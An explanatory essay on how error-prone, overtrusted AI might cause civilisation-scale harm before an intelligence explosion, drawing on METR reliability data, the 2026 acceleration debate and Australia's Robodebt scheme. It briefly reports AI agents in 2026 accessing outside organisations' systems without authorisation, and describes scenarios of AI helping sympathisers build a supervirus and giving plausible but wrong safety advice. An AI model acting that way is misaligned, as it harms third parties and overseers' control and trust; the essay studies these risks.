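# Could Error-Prone AI Cause Civilisation-Scale Harm Before an Intelligence Explosion?

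## The argument and the terms it uses

Most writing about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) concerns systems that become far more capable than people and slip out of human control. A smaller body of writing argues that an AI system could do enormous damage without superhuman ability or goals of its own, if people trust it with important work before it can do that work reliably. In *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust too much* (2026), Simon Thorne, who lectures in computing at Cardiff Metropolitan University, writes that machines "just have to be wrong – and trusted by the humans in charge".

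The claim now appears in newspaper columns as well as specialist essays, sometimes with premises it doesn't need. Random Lengths News' opinion piece *The Danger Isn't That AI Is Too Smart—It's That It's Stupid* (2026) starts from the premise that AI "is not intelligent at all". But a system that gives the right answer 98 times in 100 is useful, and its two wrong answers may do more harm than those of a worse system because people have stopped checking them. The argument does need an unreliable system with access, authority and too little oversight, as a columnist put it in ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype*.

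Few people dispute that AI errors can hurt someone. The disagreement is over whether such errors could kill millions of people or wreck institutions that whole countries depend on, and whether that could happen before AI systems start rapidly improving themselves.

### Terms

An intelligence explosion, which many writers call takeoff, is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. Transformative AI is a looser term for AI that changes the economy and society as deeply as the industrial revolution did, whether it arrives through an intelligence explosion or decades of steady work.

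Civilisation-scale harm means harm of the order of a million deaths or more, or comparable lasting damage to the institutions on which many countries depend. A million deaths is also one of the thresholds for "catastrophic" harm that Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) put to a panel of 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. This threshold is well below extinction, since nearly everyone alive would survive a disaster that only just met it, but far above any AI accident on record. A benefits scheme that wrongly ruins thousands of households doesn't meet it, nor does a software outage that grounds flights for a day.

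Overreliance means trusting an AI system's output more than its accuracy on the task justifies. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, which covers large language models (the systems behind chatbots), Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) treat overreliance as a behaviour rather than an attitude. A programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole in it has overrelied, whatever she thinks of the tool. Researchers mostly measure overreliance after the fact. According to *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), the usual method is to count how often users go along with incorrect outputs. That works in a laboratory, where the correct answers are known. In the decisions that matter most to the argument, such as judging whether a ship is carrying weapons parts or whether an attack warning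 shows real missiles, there is no correct answer to check against when someone has to decide.

Overdependence means being unable to carry on a function acceptably without the AI system, whether or not the system is accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues trace it to a long habit of letting the machine do what people could do themselves, and they point out that overdependence and overreliance can each occur without the other. They mention lawyers who filed a court brief citing six non-existent cases that a chatbot had made up. Those lawyers overrelied on the chatbot but weren't dependent on it, because they could have looked up the cases by hand. A hospital with excellent scan-reading software would be overdependent if its radiologists could no longer read scans well enough to work without it, even if nobody there trusted the software more than it deserved.

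Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. The word can confuse readers of the older literature, because Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 typology, which researchers still cite, uses it for what is now called overreliance.

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's recommendation when other evidence should make them doubt it. Thorne notes that it affects experts as well as novices, citing the American Patriot missile crews who accepted their system's misclassification in 2003 and shot down two allied aircraft. Automation bias is one of several causes of overreliance. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that people also lean on a machine to save time or get through a workload. A clerk with 400 files and one day to clear them will approve whatever the software suggests even if he thinks it's poor, and training him to be more sceptical won't change that.

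### Mediocre AI and Slopworld

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, made an early, concise version of the argument in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023). He did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a machine that can do most of the mental work people can do, to arrive soon. His near-term worry was "MAI risk", the risk from mediocre AI that is unreliable but widely deployed. By "widely" he meant both how many people use the software and how much access it has to the rest of the world. He pointed to Adept.AI, a start-up that had just raised $350 million to let language models operate more or less any software tool.

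Marcus thinks access matters more than intelligence. Many people who were not especially intelligent have done great damage in history because they had power, and power often comes from access. He wrote that a single idiot with the nuclear codes could, in principle, destroy the world.

In the essay, Marcus says less about how mediocrity itself would kill large numbers of people. In his scenario for mass death, terrorists use language models, perhaps alongside mass propaganda, to bring about a nuclear war or spread a pathogen worse than covid-19. That harm is deliberate, and the tool's unreliability doesn't contribute to it and would, if anything, hinder the terrorists. Marcus wrote that nobody has any idea how likely any of this is, except that the chance is not zero.

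"Slopworld 2035", a 2025 essay by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, is a much longer version in which error does cause the harm. ("Slop" is slang for low-quality AI output.) It opens with a short story about a corporation called Vastum, which buys an architecture firm, fires 99 per cent of the architects and offers customers a chatbot. A property developer uses it to design an apartment block. The basement is in the wrong place for the pipes, nobody has planned a boiler room, the flats grow black mould and a wheelchair user can't get in. But the service is so cheap that the developer makes more money than he would have with human architects, even after paying for repairs. The tenants are left with the defects, and because of a housing shortage they have nowhere else to go.

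The same thing then happens in one industry after another. Investors have put so much money into AI that the companies need it to replace workers now, whether or not it can do the jobs. Experts who object seem to be defending their salaries. As experts leave, the few who remain spend their days fixing the machines' mistakes, and plane crashes and blackouts become common. Finally, a firm believer in AI takes charge of American military reform and asks a chatbot for advice, and it recommends adding AI to the nuclear warning system. Engineers build the new system with AI tools. An AI code checker finds no errors, and the system passes its benchmarks and over a million hours of simulation. A few months after going live, it mistakes a cluster of escaped balloons for incoming missiles and starts a nuclear war.

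titotal gives three reasons to take this seriously. It needs much less capable AI than other doomsday scenarios, since the system only has to be good enough to fool people. It does not depend on misalignment, which is the usual term for an AI system pursuing goals its makers didn't intend: a perfectly friendly system can get people killed by doing an incompetent job, and its friendliness may lull them. And it persists as AI improves, for as long as people's trust grows faster than the systems' ability. It follows that even someone who fully expects superintelligence should worry about this, provided that superintelligence is not about to arrive.

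The first reason is less of an advantage than it looks. Lowering the demands on the machine raises the demands on the people. Somebody has to fire the experts, ignore the complaints for years and wire the warning system to the launch system, and the public has to put up with it. titotal sees this, and calls the scenario very unlikely. The public already dislikes technology companies, and a backlash would probably bring regulation long before the end of the story. That is why the story also needs an extreme turn towards oligarchy, which titotal thinks is under way but not strong enough to produce such an outcome. (titotal is more sceptical still of the conventional scenarios, in which a superintelligence takes over.)

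In the story, the bad buildings, crashes and blackouts make life worse and kill some people, but the harm reaches civilisation scale only when nuclear weapons are involved. The decade of decline explains how a country could become foolish enough to connect AI to those weapons, but doesn't cause the catastrophe by itself.

*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026) presents a variant of the argument in which the institutions, rather than the machines, are incompetent. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) It criticises most takeover stories for pitting a brilliant AI against a reasonably competent civilisation, and calls for more attention to moderately capable AI in a civilisation that handles new threats badly. These systems work slightly above human level in the fields that matter, and may have openly bad goals. In the paper's example, they slowly help human sympathisers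 to develop a "supervirus". Some of the work is described on public blogs, but the people who care have no power, and decision-makers are busy.

The essay specifies that these AIs "are not producing slop", which separates it from Marcus and titotal. The AI in the low-competence scenario succeeds at a harmful task and other people fail to stop it, whereas the AI in Slopworld fails at a useful task. One reader replied under the essay that a disaster that kills every human seems much less likely without self-improving AI, and that one big enough to stop chip production but small enough to leave survivors is more likely. That's a fair point about extinction, but a disaster of that size would still kill far more than a million people.

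### The argument in six steps

Neither Marcus nor titotal sets the argument out as a list of premises. Put together from their essays and the research on overreliance, it goes like this:

1. The system errs. What matters here is reliability, meaning how consistently a system succeeds on a kind of task, which is different from whether it can ever succeed. The philosopher-blogger Gus Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, works through an example. A model that succeeds on 80 per cent of attempts will succeed at least once in four tries 99.8 per cent of the time, but it will succeed four times out of four only 41 per cent of the time (assuming that each try is independent). The same caution applies to a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate such as 50 or 80 per cent. A 50 per cent horizon of ten hours describes a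 system that fails half of its ten-hour tasks.

2. Its errors look convincing. Language models state fabricated material in the same fluent and confident style as facts, which makes the errors hard to spot, as Ibrahim and colleagues note. Thorne reports an experiment in which non-specialists could not tell a chatbot's wrong physics answers from real expertise. A tool that fails visibly does limited damage, because people learn where it fails.

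3. Organisations adopt it for important work before they know its faults. Adoption is one person's or organisation's decision to use a technology, and diffusion is its spread through society. titotal's developer shows why a sensible buyer might adopt a bad product: he gets the savings and other people get the mould.

4. Fallback shrinks. Fallback means the people, skills and equipment that can take over when an automated system fails. An organisation that has cut its fallback far enough has become overdependent. Ibrahim and colleagues compare language models with calculators, which cost people some speed at mental arithmetic. That loss was tolerable because calculators are almost never wrong and the skill is narrow. Language models are often wrong, and the skills at stake include the judgement that people would need to catch the errors.

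5. Many places share the error, or the error reaches a system where one mistake is enough. When the same error occurs in many places at once because they share a model, a supplier or a method, engineers speak of correlated failure. Suppose that each of a thousand hospitals runs a 1 per cent risk of some serious fault in a given year. If the risks are independent, about ten hospitals have the fault each year and the rest can help. If all thousand use the same software and the risk lies in the software, then in 99 years out of 100 nothing happens, and in the other year every hospital has the fault together. The average is the same in both cases.

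6. Correction comes too late. The correction lag is the time between the first harm from a fault and the point at which someone stops the fault.

The last two steps determine whether a fault causes a catastrophe or only a scandal. A fault that kills 100 people a day would take about 27 years to kill a million, and one that kills 1,000 a day would take nearly three years. Throughout that time, people would have to miss the deaths, misread their cause, or know the cause and keep the system running. Slow harms of this kind are possible, but they need a very long correction lag. The other way to reach a million deaths is through a system such as a nuclear arsenal, where it may be too late to stop the harm by the time anyone diagnoses the fault. The correction lag hardly matters in that case, and the risk depends on whether anyone would connect an unreliable AI to the arsenal and what checks stand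 between its output and the weapons.

Step 3 is also less automatic than the essays suggest. Waymo, the robotaxi company, instead began with safety drivers inside mapped zones of suburban Phoenix, where the roads were new and the weather was good, and widened the cars' range as they proved reliable. Skorburg reports that by June 2026 they had driven over 270 million miles without a driver, with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. He also cites a survey by Pan and colleagues of people who build AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps on their own. Of the deployed agents they could measure, 68 per cent take at most ten steps before a human intervenes. Many organisations evidently know that the technology is unreliable and limit how much it does on its own.

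Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI going wrong. Incidents involving overreliance rose in number over the decade to 2025 and made up a sustained share of all incidents. Growing use of AI could explain the rise at least as well as growing credulity, and we can't tell which it was from reported incidents alone.

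An incident in the spring of 2026 followed several of the steps in sequence. Katie Bo Lillis and Zachary Cohen of CNN reported it that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. During the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme (step 1). The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which commanders are used to trusting (step 2), and circulated it. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which summarised the CNN story, armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air before officials examined the report more closely and found the error.

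The error reached a dangerous operation, which is part of step 5, but went no further because the military still had people who could check the report, and they did so just in time. The story relies on anonymous sources. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. In one source's opinion, the report "almost started a war". Boarding the ship would have been a serious provocation, but a war would have required further decisions in Washington and Beijing, by people with their own reasons to avoid one.

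Misuse is a separate route that skips several of these steps. An attacker doesn't need an institution to trust the AI or to let its own experts go. He also doesn't need the AI to be reliable if he can try many times and throw away the failures, so in Skorburg's example the 99.8 per cent figure matters to him, not the 41 per cent. A hospital or a missile crew needs the system to be right every time, so an error rate that makes it unfit for their work can still be good enough for an attack.

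The two routes sometimes overlap. Random Lengths News describes a con artist who claimed to play football for the San Francisco 49ers. He had planted the claim across the internet, so when people checked it with a search engine, the search engine's AI confirmed it. The con was deliberate, but it worked because his victims overrelied on the AI.

### The period the argument needs

The accident route needs AI that is reliable enough to be given important work but still fails often enough to do harm. If a system fails constantly, people drop it. They may even drop it too soon. Ibrahim and colleagues describe "algorithm aversion", in which people ignore a machine's accurate recommendations. If a system almost never fails, there is little error to spread. As an invented example, suppose that a system that fails one time in three gets 1 per cent of the important work, one that fails one time in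 a hundred gets 80 per cent, and one that fails one time in a million gets all of it. The share of important work that goes wrong is then about 0.3 per cent, 0.8 per cent and 0.0001 per cent respectively. The middle system does the most damage, although it is more than thirty times as reliable as the first.

The argument depends on a period when AI is good enough for people to trust but not good enough to transform society. Transformative AI could probably check the older systems' work, repair their code and replace the experts who had left, though it might create different and worse dangers.

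An early intelligence explosion would shorten this period. Steps 3 and 4 take time because ministries and hospitals have to buy the systems, reorganise around them and let their own skills lapse, and how quickly institutions do this is disputed. If AI went from middling to superhuman within a year or two, most institutions would never get that far with middling AI. If the explosion comes late or never comes, they have decades. Marcus and titotal both doubt that an explosion is close, so they also expect the dangerous period to be long. Skorburg reaches a similar view from the gap between what AI can do and what it does reliably. He thinks the gap protects people from an AI takeover for now, because a takeover would demand great reliability. But he says a recoverable catastrophe, from AI-assisted cyberattacks or from unreliable agents wired into weapons and infrastructure, "seems likely",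 though he gives no probability.

A short period could still be dangerous. One bad connection between a warning system and a weapon could be enough to cause civilisation-scale harm, and a government could make that connection in months. Older systems would also stay in use for a while after better ones appeared, as old software generally does.

*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* describes another way the two dangers could combine, which it takes from John Wentworth, a researcher on AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend). Wentworth expects developers to ask early transformative AI how to keep its more powerful successors under control. The answers could be slop, meaning plausible, wrong and too hard for anyone to verify. Developers who believed them would build the successors. The error would then cause harm after the intelligence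 explosion, through systems that developers had wrongly believed were safe to build.

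## How capable and how reliable AI systems are in 2026

The accident route, in which people trust faulty AI, doesn't obviously fit the best systems of late 2026. Their makers say these systems have answered mathematical questions that had been open for years, so "mediocre", the word Marcus used in 2023, seems out of date. But according to OpenAI's own November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, agents working alone at the company still fail at more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

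### Time horizons

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the task took a person. The agent's 50 and 80 per cent time horizons are the task lengths, in human working time, at which the curve predicts those chances of success. They measure how hard the tasks are rather than how long the agent runs, and when agents succeed they usually finish several times faster than people.

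The 50 per cent horizon has grown quickly. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In May 2026 METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more.

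Time horizons are much shorter if the agent has to succeed 80 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80 per cent horizon of Mythos Preview at 4 hours. The drop was larger for Claude Opus 4.5, which was tested on an older version of METR's task suite. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent and 27 minutes at 80 per cent.

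Even an 80 per cent success rate is far below what a hospital or an air force would want. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains that a graph based on a 50 per cent success rate doesn't address reliability at all, and that nobody has data at 95 or 99 per cent. METR says that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would require many more tasks, nearly all of them very short, and that a handful of faulty tasks would distort the result. It expects the horizon at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at similar rates. That may be right, but buyers still wouldn't know how long the 99 per cent horizon is today.

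METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To measure a model, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes, and the newest models pass nearly everything in the suite. Lee points out that the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 already had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Mythos Preview was still the latest addition to METR's chart in August 2026. For newer systems, people extrapolate from other benchmarks. Naam reproduces one such estimate of 30 to 40 hours, by Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

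Real work is harder than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and come with clear criteria for success. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists the differences that METR acknowledges. A computer scores every task, no task involves other agents, and very few of them punish mistakes. The last difference matters most for this argument, because an agent that breaks something and then repairs it passes METR's test, whereas a missile crew may not be able to correct a mistake.

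Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of agents. He finds that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools at OpenAI. Projections for current models are 41 times longer than his figure for Google and 33 times longer than his figure for OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, but an expert who knows the project well might work only up to ten times faster, so this doesn't explain the whole gap.

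### Small error rates in long work

Suppose that an agent gets each step of a job right 99 per cent of the time, that the job has 100 steps, and that one wrong step spoils it. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing the job correctly is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37 per cent. The same sum for other values:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
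| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To finish 99 jobs of 100 steps out of every 100, the agent may fail at only about one step in 10,000.

Independence means that the chance of an error at one step is the same whatever happened at the others. Real errors tend to cluster. In the extreme case, the agent fails every step of one job in 100 and makes no errors in the other 99. It still gets 99 per cent of all steps right, but it also completes 99 per cent of its jobs. The 37 per cent completion rate is therefore pessimistic if the 99 per cent is a true average over long jobs. It may be too optimistic if the 99 per cent comes from a tidy test of single steps, because by step 90 of a long job the agent is working from a lot of its own earlier output.

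METR's results suggest that failures cluster a good deal on particular tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Opus 4.5 also evidently fails some quite short tasks while completing some long ones. An agent that failed at a constant rate per minute of work would have an 80 per cent horizon about a third as long as its 50 per cent horizon, but for Opus 4.5 it was less than a tenth as long.

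Error-checking affects the chance of success more than clustering does. If the agent, or someone watching it, catches and repairs nine errors in ten, a 1 per cent error rate per step becomes 0.1 per cent, and the chance of finishing the 100-step job rises from 37 to 90 per cent. If the check catches only half of the errors, the chance is 61 per cent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and use of tools. An agent can also repeat the whole job. When failure is obvious, for example because the program crashes, an agent with a 37 per cent success rate needs about 2.7 attempts on average to succeed.

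All of this depends on somebody noticing the error. A second copy of the same model is a poor checker for tasks like the third of tasks that GPT-5 failed every time, because it is likely to go wrong in the same place. People are better at catching those errors when they check, but overreliance leads them to check less. If a reviewer who used to catch nine errors in ten now catches five, the failure rate on the 100-step job rises from about 10 per cent to 39 per cent with the same AI.

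### Reliability apart from accuracy

Two systems with the same accuracy can be very different to work with. Suppose both get 90 per cent of cases right, but one always fails on the same kind of case and flags it as doubtful. A manager can send those cases to a person. If the other fails at random and gives every answer with the same high confidence, the manager has to check everything or accept the errors.

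Researchers have started to measure these properties separately. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) borrows its framework from safety-critical engineering, including nuclear power, and divides reliability into four parts. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions. Robustness is whether its performance declines gradually or fails abruptly when conditions change. Predictability covers whether the agent's confidence matches its accuracy and whether it can recognise that it is likely to fail. Safety is how often the agent breaks the limits people set for it, and how bad the consequences are. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey from September, adds recoverability and governability for agents that act on the outside world.

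The survey also notes that most failures of AI agents are benign and a few are catastrophic, so the average failure rate can stay low while the expected damage is high. It adds that the ranking of agents changes with the choice of tasks, their difficulty and the judge. A hospital therefore can't learn much from a leaderboard about how well the top system will work for its own patients.

GPT-5's mixed results on a third of its two-hour tasks show inconsistency. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* describes a test of robustness in which the company Opper asked 53 models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Of these, 42 advised walking, which leaves the car at home. Yubo Li and colleagues then tested six open-source models and found that the short distance influenced the answer between 8.7 and 38 times as much as the purpose of the trip. The same fault might matter on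 more serious questions, because a model that follows the usual pattern (short distance, so walk) does well on ordinary cases but goes wrong on a case that differs in one important detail.

Another of R&D World's examples suggests that calibration is no better in everyday use. A user asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time a mile run, stopped it after a few seconds, and was confidently given a time of "10 minutes and 12 seconds". The voice model could not start a timer. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that OpenAI's own staff supervise agents closely because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial correction. These examples show types of failure but don't give a failure rate for any job that matters, and a rate for one job might not apply to another.

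### What the strongest systems can do

AI systems now match or beat specialists on some of the hardest tests of knowledge and reasoning. R&D World reports that a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, models reached 93 per cent in 2025, compared with 81.2 per cent for human experts.

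OpenAI claims that its models can do much more than answer test questions. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the company's latest models have "transformative capabilities" in mathematics and cybersecurity. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year, and that after an upgrade to one model, answers to long-standing questions began to arrive one after another in a single chat thread. A system that does this may be transformative for mathematicians, though it has not yet changed the economy as the industrial revolution did. Unreliable systems are also unusually useful in mathematics, because mathematicians can check proofs and discard the bad ones.

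The laboratories also report that AI is doing more of their own research. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to the November report, agents' unaided success rate rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The two reports are consistent, because a system that can sometimes do several days' work may still fail at about two-thirds of four-to-eight-hour tasks.

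Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that some of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to give to agents. It also reports that pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing some ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead for long, while others complained that the agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop".

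### Whether an intelligence explosion has begun

In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that document was less definite, and METR calculated a 1.97-fold speed-up from one of its indicators. In September, Anthropic's technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 put the figure at 1.5 or more, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

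METR, an outside research group, has since spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and about 15 of its staff, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the processing power used in training) was not the cause, and it tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has raised it about 1.8 times. It is still unproven that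 AI alone has doubled Anthropic's pace, but the evidence is much closer to showing that than it was in the summer.

The estimate is fragile, though. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. In informal polls, employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. OpenAI, whose models also improved unusually fast in 2026, attributes most of its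 progress to long-term research and investment in compute, and only part of it to automation.

In a smaller experiment by METR, agents working alone achieved modest results. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR set six models to speed up the training of a small language model, a task volunteers had already worked on for two years. Each agent could spend up to $10,000. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no improvements that were confirmed when checked, while GPT-5.5 made an improvement of about 1 per cent and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. METR roughly estimates that people pay about $2,500 for each 1 per cent improvement.

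An intelligence explosion has to be self-reinforcing. If AI assistance doubles the pace of research and the pace then stays there, progress is faster but not explosive. In an explosion, the better models would raise the pace again, and the next models would raise it further. One year of data from one company isn't enough to tell whether that is happening. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR understands AI is not yet making major autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

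So the evidence doesn't show that an explosion has begun or that one is far off. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but said it was not confident, having changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Pachocki thinks a flood of basic advances in training could come as soon as 2027. If he is right, the period in which institutions could come to depend on middling AI may be short, but it could last for many years if Naam is right about how slowly performance on real work is improving.

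### Uneven rather than incompetent

AI systems in 2026 are uneven rather than incompetent, and some can do original mathematics. The AI Index found that the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks was right 50.1 per cent of the time, against 90.1 per cent for people, in the same period that another model won olympiad gold. Newer models may well read clocks better, but OpenAI's agents were just as uneven in the autumn of 2026. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models to users. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

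The laboratories' own agents were also both highly capable and unreliable. In 2026 some of them accessed outside organisations' systems without authorisation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* calls these "multiple high-profile hacking incidents". OpenAI paused some of its training after one of them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

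The argument still holds if we call AI uneven rather than incompetent, and one part of it gets stronger. Only a foolish or desperate organisation would give important work to a system that was simply incompetent, but even a careful one can misjudge an uneven system. Anyone who wins an olympiad medal can read a clock, so a manager who judges an AI system as she would a job applicant will infer from its best results that it can do simpler things too. She may then stop checking the simple tasks that it gets wrong.

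Because AI systems are good at some tasks and bad at others, an organisation that knows which tasks a system fails at can keep those for people and hand over the rest. OpenAI's researchers may already be doing this. The argument that error-prone AI could cause civilisation-scale harm therefore depends on failures that organisations don't discover until serious damage has been done. How quickly they discover a failure depends on the task. OpenAI's engineers can see when an agent has botched the launch of a training run, but an office that uses the same agent to decide who owes it money may learn of a mistake only when people complain, and it may not believe them.

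## Automated decisions in government, from Robodebt to language models

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to demand money from about 433,000 current and former welfare recipients. When they complained, ministers defended the scheme. Robodebt used no AI, but it is a completed example of a government trusting a crude system with decisions about a large number of people. A Royal Commission and a court have examined in detail how it began and why it took so long to end.

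### How averaging created false debts

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Someone who earns nothing in a fortnight is entitled to help for that fortnight, even if they were well paid a month earlier. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had the fortnightly earnings that people declared. It could also get the total pay that each employer had reported from the tax office, often for a whole financial year. Robodebt spread that total evenly over the fortnights it covered and compared the result with what the person had declared.

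Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully declaring no earnings. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. Suppose also, using invented rates, that her benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. An income of A$1,000 would cut it by A$450, so the system would calculate an overpayment of A$5,850 over the 13 fortnights. The scheme could add a 10 per cent penalty, bringing her bill to A$6,435 even though she owes nothing.

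All the system's input figures in this example are correct, and averaging would give the right answer for anyone who earned the same amount each fortnight, but it fails for people with uneven earnings. Many people claim benefits because their work has stopped or become irregular, so the method was least accurate for the people it was aimed at. Peter Whiteford, who analysed averaging for the Royal Commission, writes in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

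### From 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week

The department had compared tax and welfare records for years before Robodebt. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), staff treated a mismatch as the start of an inquiry. Each year they selected the roughly 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the best evidence of overpayment. An officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to say what it had paid and when.

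In September 2016, after a trial with around 1,000 people, the department began sending 20,000 notices a week, 52 times the old rate of reviews, although a notice involved much less work. The government had identified 866,857 possible overpayments in three financial years alone. It expected a package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

The department could work at that speed because it had handed the checking to the recipients. They had to go online and explain the mismatch, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, though the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. The staff who designed the letters left out the compliance team's telephone number so that people would have to use the website. If a recipient didn't reply, the system averaged the employer's figure and raised a debt.

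In Robodebt's 2015 trials, only about 40 per cent of people contacted the department, partly because it was writing to old addresses. Some people who did respond logged on and confirmed a correct annual total, without any warning that the system would then average it across the year and bill them. A departmental lawyer defended averaging in 2017 as a last resort, but the overview in Tasmanian Times records that by 27 January that year, 99,404 people had debts based on it, 76 per cent of everyone who had been through the online system. Some of them may really have owed money.

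### The bill

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach put the unlawful debts at no less than A$1.763 billion, or about A$4,100 for each of the 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from some 381,000 of them, by cutting their current benefits, taking their tax refunds or drawing on their bank accounts. (The Royal Commission's totals, from three years earlier, are slightly lower.)

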